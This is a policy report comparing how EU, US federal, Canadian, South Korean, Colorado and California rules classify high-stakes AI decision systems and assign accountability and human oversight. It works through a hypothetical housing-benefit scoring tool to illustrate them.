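# Evidence Before Deployment and Human Oversight for High-Stakes AI: What National Frameworks Require

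## The five duties and the main frameworks

A high-stakes use of artificial intelligence (AI) is one that can seriously affect a person's rights, safety, livelihood or access to essential services. The term for such uses is "high-risk" in the European Union, "high-impact" in South Korea and in US federal policy, and "consequential" in Colorado. The rules for them are similar, at least on paper, and tend to amount to five duties: sort uses of AI by risk, name who is accountable, produce evidence before the system goes live, keep effective human oversight, and keep the power to restrict or stop the system. A framework is any law, regulation, government directive or official guidance that sets such expectations, enforceable or not.

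### A housing-benefit system and the people around it

A hypothetical example illustrates the duties. A public agency pays part of the rent for people on low incomes. It gets more applications than its caseworkers can read promptly, so it buys a scoring system from a software company. The system uses the application form (income, savings, rent, who lives in the household), the applicant's earlier claims, and any tax or payroll records the agency can lawfully match to the applicant. The company trained it on several years of the agency's decisions. For each application, it produces a score from 0 to 100 and a recommendation to approve or refuse. A caseworker sees both on screen next to the file and issues the decision.

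Suppose an applicant works irregular hours and had one unusually good month. The system projects that month's income over the whole year, puts the applicant above the limit, and recommends refusal. The caseworker accepts the recommendation. The applicant now can't cover the rent, and could be in arrears or facing eviction before anyone looks at an appeal. A wrongful approval costs public money, and perhaps leads to a demand for repayment later, but the agency, unlike the applicant, can absorb the loss.

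*Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the EU AI Act's preamble, describes applicants for housing assistance, among others, as "typically dependent" on the benefit and "in a vulnerable position" in relation to the authority that decides. The European Commission also notes in *AI Act*, its overview of the law, that people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes unfair treatment hard to detect in, for example, a benefit application.

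The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. The agency is the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work. The caseworker is an *overseer*, the person whose job is to watch the system, review its outputs or step in. Some US laws use the term "developer" for the provider. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, describes deployers as "users", a word that could equally mean the caseworker.

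The split between provider and deployer matters because only the company knows how it trained the model, and only the agency knows its applicants. The agency often can't look inside the product at all. In the US, White House memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test the product another way, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

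### What the duties ask for and how they connect

Sorting requires somebody to work out whether the scoring system counts as a high-stakes use. If it doesn't, most of the other duties don't apply.

Accountability means that a named person or organisation answers for the system and for its effects on applicants. In the housing case, the company and the agency will share this accountability, and their contract may not settle how much each one bears.

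Pre-deployment evidence consists of the tests, assessments and documents that must exist before anyone sells or uses the system. The most common item is an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, its benefits, the people it affects, the likely harms and the safeguards.

Human oversight enables a person to notice a bad recommendation and override it by disregarding, changing or reversing it. Many frameworks add human review on request, where a person reconsiders a decision if the applicant asks.

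The power to restrict or stop lets someone narrow the system's use, suspend it or withdraw it when it goes wrong.

A stop rule shows how much these duties depend on each other. Say the agency commits to suspending the system if more than 3 percent of its refusals turn out to be wrong. The agency needs monitoring to count wrong refusals, and it needs the earlier tests because a rise in the count means little without a figure from before launch. Somebody must have the authority to switch the system off, and enough caseworkers must still know how to handle applications by hand, or the benefit will stop as well.

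Caseworkers' overrides are an unreliable source for that count, though they seem the easiest to use. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation without checking has an override rate of zero, as does one who checks every file carefully and finds no errors. An agency can't distinguish the two from the log alone.

Some frameworks link these duties through required documents. Under M-25-21, someone inside the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments then go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign. If a high-impact use does not comply with the memorandum's minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* links the duties at a different point. It requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact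 Assessment, a questionnaire, before a system goes into production. The result determines which further requirements apply, and the questionnaire also supplies part of the evidence.

### Laws, orders to government, and guidance

A binding law comes from a legislature, or from a regulator using powers a legislature gave it. It can apply to private companies, and a regulator or a court can enforce it. Examples include the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's regulations on automated decisions.

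An order that binds only government is a set of instructions from the executive to its own departments. It can be as strict as a statute, with deadlines and mandatory documents, but members of the public generally cannot enforce it in court. M-25-21 states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If an agency skipped its impact assessment, a housing applicant could not sue under the memorandum, though some other law might give her grounds.

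Orders are also easy to replace. M-25-21 rescinded and replaced a Biden administration memorandum, M-24-10, though the policy changed less than one might expect from a change of government. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, and finds that both require agencies to have minimum practices in place before they use AI.

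Departments can also loosen such rules themselves. M-25-21 lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and, where law and policy allow, publish a summary. The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21 should still limit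 them, though how firmly will depend on officials in the same executive branch.

Voluntary guidance has no legal force, even when its content overlaps heavily with a law. The European Commission's AI Pact, for example, invites providers and deployers to meet the AI Act's key obligations, but a company can ignore the Pact without breaking any rule.

The orders in North America already apply in full, while several of the laws do not, so ranking the instruments by legal form, with laws at the top, would be misleading at present. The table shows the position in December 2026.

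| Instrument | Kind | Whom it binds | Start of its high-stakes duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Law | Providers and deployers, including foreign firms that put AI on the EU market | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Order to government | Federal executive agencies | 3 April 2026 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Order to government | Federal institutions | April 2019 |
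| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Law | Businesses, including foreign ones | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for most fines |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Law | Developers and deployers of tools for decisions about Colorado residents | 1 January 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Regulation with the force of law | Businesses above certain thresholds | 1 January 2027 |

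### The European Union

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which covers AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

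High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. Some are parts of products already covered by their own safety laws. Others stand alone, and Annex III of the Act lists their uses. Statewatch's *Annex I*, the civil liberties group's reprint of that list, includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The housing-benefit system fits that description closely.

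The law firm Cooley describes the Act as applying globally to providers, deployers, importers and distributors that place AI on the EU market. A Texas software company that sells the scoring system to a Spanish agency therefore has to comply.

An agency does not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems. Those rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, but a simplification package, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used for access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. A separate grace period covers some systems that reach the market before the rules start, which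 gives an agency a reason to buy early. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against reading the amendment as a general pause, since the Act's bans, for example, are not paused.

### The two orders to government

M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, covers AI that federal agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others run on their behalf. It excludes national security systems and exempts the intelligence agencies from its minimum practices. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when used for certain listed purposes, including requests for access to public housing.

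High-impact uses trigger seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- ongoing monitoring
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, intervention and accountability
- human review and appeal for the people affected, where appropriate
- a channel for feedback from users and the public

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document all this. Limited pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum does not cover city or state housing offices, so in the example it would protect applicants only where a federal agency runs the scheme or has someone run it on its behalf.

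The memorandum is still in use. In late August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the federal government, issued its own interpretation of it for agencies that want to use AI in recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports its central point, that an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI-assisted result. By the same reasoning, a housing benefit agency could conclude that its caseworkers' review takes the scoring system out of the high-impact category and so exempts it from all seven practices. That seems odd, because human oversight is one of the seven.

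Some recent US documents use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older ones use AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to make the switch, but Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

Canada's directive is the oldest of the six instruments. It dates from April 2019 and sets requirements for federal institutions, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a Canadian government wiki. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the federal government, and its directives are mandatory for federal organisations, as a Government of Canada consultation paper explains.

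The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to partial as well as full automation, so a caseworker's involvement does not exempt a system. Its examples include the assessment of benefit applications. The impact assessment now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and departments must publish the results. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive before they adopt AI.

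### South Korea, Colorado and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to both Korean and foreign companies. It covers three areas: high-impact AI, safety obligations for high-performance models, and transparency for generative AI (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). The duties for high-impact AI include human oversight, user protection and record-keeping (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026).

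Enforcement is mild so far. A business that breaks the high-impact rules can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), but only after ignoring a formal corrective order. The ministry in charge is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. It is unclear whether a wrongly refused housing benefit would qualify.

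Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before its main duties applied. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and regulates "automated decision-making technology" rather than high-risk systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarises the new duties as transparency, documentation and consumer rights, which apply when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. The duties cover decisions made from 1 January 2027, though the firm cautioned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them. In July, National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) still gave the January date and advised companies that make decisions about Colorado residents to start preparing.

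California introduced similar requirements through privacy law, when its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), adopted rules under the state's existing consumer privacy act. CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) sets 1 January 2027 as the date from which businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply. Their duty to carry out risk assessments began a year earlier, but they have until April 2028 to send the regulator a summary. The rules apply to businesses, so they do not cover a public housing agency, though they could cover a private landlord that screened tenants with the same software.

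Even then, a landlord whose employee really decides each case could argue that California's automated-decision rules don't apply. The state's definition, as quoted by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's material-influence test would probably still cover the same software used in the same way.

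## Which uses count as high-stakes

Colorado and California can treat the same landlord's software differently because they define the regulated class differently. Frameworks mostly define it by listing uses, by describing an effect on people, or by scoring each system with a questionnaire, and several mix these methods. Some laws also separately classify general-purpose models by the computing power used to train them. The method affects who first decides whether a system belongs to the regulated class and what arguments can remove it.

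### Software too simple to count

A harmful system can be exempt regardless of its use if it doesn't meet the legal definition of AI. The housing applicant lost her benefit when the software projected one good month's income over a whole year. A programmer could produce the same error with one line of code that multiplies last month's pay by twelve. M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so it would not cover that code. The EU AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, so it would probably not cover the code either.

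Canada and Colorado have wider definitions. Canada's directive applies to any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It excludes, among other things, calculators, databases and spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. Software that applied a fixed formula to each application and recommended a result would probably still be covered. It makes no difference to an applicant whether a trained model or a formula got her income wrong, so the wider definitions seem more appropriate.

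### Lists of uses

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I, if those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. In that assessment, an outside body establishes that the product meets the legal requirements. The housing system falls under Article 6(2), which covers the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III.

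Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses the annex names. The list of uses is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) uses examples to explain the annex. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, and a final version still seems to be pending. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but providers and regulators will probably rely on it.

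The draft leaves little doubt that the housing system is high-risk. It names housing benefits and gives an almost identical example, a tool that determines whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. A tool that only ranks applications for income support is also high-risk, because the order affects when people get their money. Software that only determines which official should handle a file is not high-risk. Nor is a tool for granting tax relief, however much the relief is worth to a household, because the Commission does not regard tax relief as a benefit in itself.

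The provider classifies the system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a company markets a scoring tool for every kind of organisation and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales examples include them. If a company sold a tool for sorting customer complaints and an agency adapted it to judge housing claims, the agency would take on a provider's obligations.

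M-25-21 lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers requests for critical federal services and benefits, decisions on continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. Unlike Annex III, the list is open-ended, so an agency must also check unlisted uses against the memorandum's general definition.

Fraud detection shows how widely the lists can differ. Suppose the agency buys a second tool, which flags suspicious housing claims for an investigator. The Commission's draft counts such a tool as high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a payment even if the investigator finds nothing. M-25-21 presumes it is high-impact. Colorado's law excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology from its definition of a consequential decision, so the law probably would not cover the tool.

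### Tests of effect

M-25-21's general definition depends on whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision, and on how that decision affects people's interests, including civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing or critical government services. A refusal of housing benefit therefore easily meets the second condition.

"Principal basis" is harder to apply because the memorandum gives no percentage or weighting, though the word "a" before it implies that a decision can have more than one. The agency could argue that its caseworkers decide based on the file, in which the score is one item among many. An applicant's lawyer could answer that caseworkers start from the recommendation to refuse, which is shown beside the file.

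The presumption is of limited help because it applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for decisions in the fifteen categories, so an agency must settle the harder half of the definition before the presumption applies. A footnote confirms that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact. But if an official concludes that a use in one of those categories doesn't meet the definition, the memorandum requires written documentation. That requirement would be pointless if an agency could reach the same conclusion informally, so the safer reading is that the agency must document its reasoning.

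Colorado's law covers seven domains, one of which is essential government services and public benefits, "including eligibility and renewal determinations". The technology must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output must be a more than minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. This is a much lower threshold than "a principal basis", since a factor can be more than minimal without being close to the main one.

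An effect test can cover a use that nobody thought to list. Its weakness is that an agency has to classify a system before launch, when it can only guess how heavily its staff will rely on the output.

### Canada's score

Canada's directive covers systems of every risk level. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, each answer in the directive's questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, is worth points based on how much risk it introduces or mitigates. The risk points add up to a raw impact score. Points for safeguards, such as audit trails, recourse for clients and privacy protection, add up to a separate mitigation score.

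Under its long-standing rule, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score if a department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, and otherwise deducts nothing. The result is the current score. A current score of up to 25 percent of the maximum is impact level I, up to 50 percent is level II, up to 75 percent is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose a federal department ran the housing scheme and its answers scored 56 percent of the available risk points. The figure is invented, but a middling-to-high score is plausible because the applicants are vulnerable, a refusal can leave someone without a home, the data include tax and payroll records, and the vendor may keep the model secret. The table shows the resulting score with weaker and with stronger safeguards.

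| | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score (share of maximum) | 56% | 56% |
| Mitigation score (share of maximum) | 70% | 82% |
| Deduction | None | 15% of 56, or 8.4 points |
| Current score | 56% | 47.6% |
| Impact level | III | II |

At level III a person must make the final decision, but at level II the system can decide without direct human involvement. The department still needs a peer review at level II and must give applicants notice in plain language. A department that describes enough safeguards could therefore drop the requirement for a caseworker's decision, arguably the safeguard applicants would care about most.

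The deduction lowers a system's level only when its raw score is just above a threshold. It moves a system from level III to level II if the raw score is between 50 and about 59 percent of the maximum (50 divided by 0.85 is 58.8). A system with a raw score of 65 percent would fall to about 55 and stay at level III. Still, departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and a one-point difference in mitigation can decide whether they get the whole deduction or none of it. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that such scores can create their own risks through errors or misinterpretation, especially where documentation and guidance are limited.

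Actual impact scores can be quite low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload give a raw impact score of 30 points and a mitigation score of 29. The department got no deduction, so the current score is also 30, which places the tool at level I. Level I does not require peer review, notice or gender-based analysis. The assessment describes a process that gives priority to active claims. Under the Commission's draft, a European tool that set priorities among applications for unemployment support would be high-risk if it affected when people were paid.

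### Exits from the class

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing documents into fixed folders
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished report
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
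- prepares for an assessment, for example by pointing a caseworker to the relevant legal provisions

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Two examples in its draft show roughly where the exemption ends. A chatbot that tells a case handler facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. One that answers legal questions about that applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

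The housing system's outputs rule out an exemption, because a score goes beyond a narrow procedural task and a specific recommendation on a case goes beyond preparation. The company also could not split the product into an income estimator and an eligibility checker and exempt each part, since the draft treats components that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the four conditions for exemption it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or economic situation. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, but predicting an applicant's income from her payroll records almost certainly is. The system would therefore probably remain high-risk even if the company deleted the recommendation and showed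 the caseworker only the projected income.

The provider assesses for itself whether its system is exempt, without a regulator's advance approval. It writes down which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and registers the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, can later ask for the assessment, overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database, which would be an easy precaution for the housing agency.

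M-25-21 lets an agency determine in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. An "appropriate agency official" prepares the determination and notifies the chief AI officer, who must give it to the Office of Management and Budget on request and can reverse it at any time. The agency also publishes a summary, as far as law and policy allow. A determination goes further than a waiver because it removes all seven minimum practices at once. Some agencies reclassified uses when the April 2026 deadline arrived.

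In both the EU and the US, the organisation that wants to sell or use the AI makes the first judgement. A European provider must show that its product fits one of four kinds of task and does not profile people. A US official only has to conclude that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision, which is a judgement about how colleagues use it. In Canada, a department whose system supports decisions on benefits has no comparable exemption and can only score lower.

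### Whether a human reviewer takes the system out

The most contested question is whether a caseworker's involvement changes the classification. Suppose the caseworker in the example (the "clerk" in the table) follows the recommendation in 98 percent of cases. The answers below assume that each rule applies to the organisation. The California answer therefore assumes a private landlord. In Colorado, a deployer must be "a person doing business" in the state, and it is not obvious that a public agency qualifies.

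| Rule | What decides the matter | With the 98 percent clerk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | The provider's intended purpose | In |
| M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis | In, unless the agency shows independent review |
| Canada's directive | Whether the system makes or supports a decision | In, at a level set by the score |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Whether the output materially influences the decision | In |
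| California's rules | Whether the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Depends on what the clerk does |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Listed use and significant impact, with weight on human involvement | Probably out |
| EU data protection law, after SCHUFA | Whether the decision-maker draws strongly on the score | Probably in |

The Commission's draft states most clearly that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it cannot change what a system is for. The human's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, and a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring human involvement.

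M-25-21 takes a similar but less firm position, stating that a high-impact determination "is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". The word "possible" leaves room for the independent-review argument that the Office of Personnel Management accepts in hiring. To make that argument here, the agency would need to show that the clerk looked at the income records and worked out eligibility himself, and a 98 percent agreement rate would cast doubt on that.

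Canada's questionnaire gives fewer points to partial automation than to full automation, so the clerk's presence might lower the system's level, but the directive would still apply.

California's regulator has a three-part test for human involvement, based on what the clerk knows, does and has the power to change. The landlord may be outside the automated-decision rules, even at 98 percent, if the clerk understands the score's limits, reads each rental application and can reject the score. The rules apply if he only clicks through a queue, because the software has then substantially replaced him.

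South Korea's statute lists high-impact areas, including decisions by public bodies on people's eligibility for public services, which on its face covers housing benefit. The science ministry has taken a narrower view. In its guidance, it gives weight to whether a person takes part in the final decision, and officials suggested when the law took effect that few systems besides highly autonomous vehicles would qualify at present. On that reading, a benefits system might not count as high-impact if a clerk makes the final decision, even a clerk who nearly always follows the system's recommendation. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact.

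The SCHUFA case predates all of these texts except Canada's directive, and it concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rather than the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but said that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

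The Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's position in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's step counted as the decision, the borrower would be unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA, which had the information, or the bank, which lacked it.

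A clerk who follows a score 98 percent of the time seems to draw strongly on it. The ruling does not fit the housing example perfectly, though, because SCHUFA calculated the scores itself, whereas the agency may run the company's software on its own computers. If it does, a court would have to decide whether the clerk's step was real enough to stop the decision being solely automated, and the ruling suggests that a formality would not be enough. Article 22 prohibits a solely automated decision unless an exception applies, whereas the AI Act permits the use but adds testing and paperwork. For a benefits agency, the most likely exception is a law that authorises automated decisions and includes safeguards.

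The AI Act now reaches a similar result for credit scores in a different way. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a credit agency whose scores other firms use to make decisions on loans or housing. The scoring system is high-risk even though the agency running it does not make those decisions.

Whichever rule applies, the 98 percent figure does not show how often the score changes outcomes. Suppose the caseworkers handle 10,000 applications a year and depart from the recommendation in 200. If they would have decided 700 cases differently without seeing the score, then it changed at least 500 outcomes. If they would have decided only 200 differently, it may have changed none. The agency could find out by having some caseworkers decide files without seeing the score, but few agencies will have done that before they have to classify the system.

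Critics object to rules that exempt a system from the high-stakes class when a person reviews its output. They argue that the cheapest way for an agency to comply is to hire a reviewer and give him, say, 400 files a day. The agency then avoids the duties to test the system, train the reviewer and monitor the results, which might have made his review effective. California's three-part test is meant to prevent this, but the business itself decides whether it meets the test, and an applicant will rarely know enough to challenge that decision.

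One objection to a wider scope is that it burdens harmless tools. A benefits office may use AI to translate letters, transcribe interviews or find the right regulation. If every tool that touches an eligibility decision needs a full set of assessments, a small office might stop using the translation tool, and applicants who don't speak the language would be worse off.

Regulators can limit the burden on low-risk tools without a test that depends on how carefully people review the output. Canada's method keeps these tools in scope but imposes few requirements on them. The EU and Colorado exclude tools by task. Colorado, for instance, leaves out a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Sorting by task is probably the better approach, because a regulator can tell from the product whether it gives a recommendation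 but would find it much harder to see how much care a clerk takes.

The Commission's draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a busy case handler may read only the summary. If a similar tool summarised a housing applicant's payslips and left out that her high pay one month was a one-off, she could lose the benefit just as she could through a bad score, yet the tool would be exempt.

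## Who answers for the system and for the decision

An applicant who loses her housing benefit because the software misread one month of unusually high income may want a correction to the software, the reason for the refusal, and money for the rent she now owes. Policy documents tend to call all of these "accountability". Separate terms, namely a duty to act, a duty to explain and liability for harm, are clearer because the law often assigns them to different organisations.

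M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test AI systems but does not make them liable to applicants. In Colorado, a landlord will have to explain what a screening tool contributed to a refusal, even if only the developer can change the tool. An EU importer may have to compensate someone injured by a foreign product it did not help design.

### Provider and deployer duties in the EU

The AI Act gives design duties to the provider, and *Article 16* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists them. The provider must meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment before sale, register it, and correct it if necessary. It must also put its name and address on the system or in the accompanying documents, so an applicant's lawyer can find out who made it.

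Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the agency using the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system on them. A public authority must not use a high-risk system that is not in the EU database.

Responsibility for input data is harder to divide. The agency must ensure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it sent the software only the applicant's latest payslip, the bad projection looks like the agency's failure. If it sent twelve payslips and the model gave nearly all the weight to the last one, the fault is probably in the company's design, though the refusal letter would look the same.

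Only the agency has to explain the decision to the applicant. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22* gives the example of a rejected job applicant, and the right would cover a refused housing applicant too. The agency's explanation will depend on what the company told it about the model.

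### How a buyer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives three ways this can happen. In the housing example, they would be:

- The agency puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- The agency substantially modifies a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
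- The agency changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, as with the complaint-sorting tool that an agency adapts to judge housing claims.

Substantial modification is the hardest of these to recognise. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If the agency retrained the model on its own recent decisions, whether that counted as a substantial modification would depend partly on whether the company had planned for retraining in that assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on such changes and on responsibilities along the value chain.

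After the switch, the original company is no longer the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

An agency that ignored such a warning would have to prove that the model conforms, even though the company that made it has no duty to give the agency any documents. That is harsh on the agency, though probably fair to the company. In practice, the agency would have to pay the company to cooperate or abandon the project.

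### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado relies mainly on developers to inform deployers. SB 26-189 requires a developer to tell each deployer the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them. The developer must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and give notice of material updates.

The deployer must notify people that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language and tell the person how to ask for more information.

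The developer may withhold trade secrets from the deployer, and the deployer may withhold them from the consumer, as long as each discloses that it is withholding something. The deployer also doesn't have to pass on details of the system that the developer never supplied. So a rejected tenant could get a letter that complies with the law and still not learn why the tool scored her badly.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Colorado's new law drops the duties of care, risk management and impact assessment imposed by the repealed 2024 act. The new law keeps much of the earlier duty to explain.

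SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue, but it affects lawsuits under the state's existing discrimination laws. In those lawsuits, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. If a tenant wins $50,000 and the court assigns 70 percent of the fault to the developer and 30 percent to the landlord, the developer owes $35,000 and the landlord owes $15,000. If the landlord is insolvent, the tenant may lose the $15,000, because the law does not itself make each defendant liable for the whole sum.

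The developer is liable only if the landlord used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or configured it, and the tool materially influenced the decision. The law generally voids contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discriminatory conduct to the other, but either party can insure itself. A tenant whom the software assessed wrongly has a claim under these rules only if she can show unlawful discrimination, for instance that the software's treatment of irregular income disadvantaged a protected group more than others.

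South Korea's AI Basic Act puts its duties on "AI business operators", which either develop AI or use it to offer a product or service. For high-impact AI, they must, among other things, manage risks and be able to explain the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically feasible. Someone who only receives the product or service is a user and has no such duties. It is not obvious whether a housing agency that uses the company's software would have these duties. The agency could argue that it is only a user, but it could also be seen as an operator because it uses the software to provide a service to the public.

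### The official who signs

M-25-21 goes further than these laws in assigning duties to specific officials. The Office of Management and Budget requires the head of each agency to have a Chief AI Officer, who may also hold another post, such as chief information officer. The officer keeps the agency's inventory of AI uses, sets up the process for identifying high-impact ones and oversees compliance. Larger agencies must also have a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair and members from offices such as budget, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights.

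Agencies must enable trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk of a particular system. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the results of the programme that uses it. For housing benefit, that suggests the head of the benefit programme rather than someone in IT.

Suppose the independent reviewer comments that nobody tested the system on people with irregular hours, and the programme head reads the comment and signs anyway. The memorandum does not require her to answer it or to order the missing test. But if the system later wrongly refuses such people, she can't plausibly claim that nobody told her, which is probably the main value of the signature.

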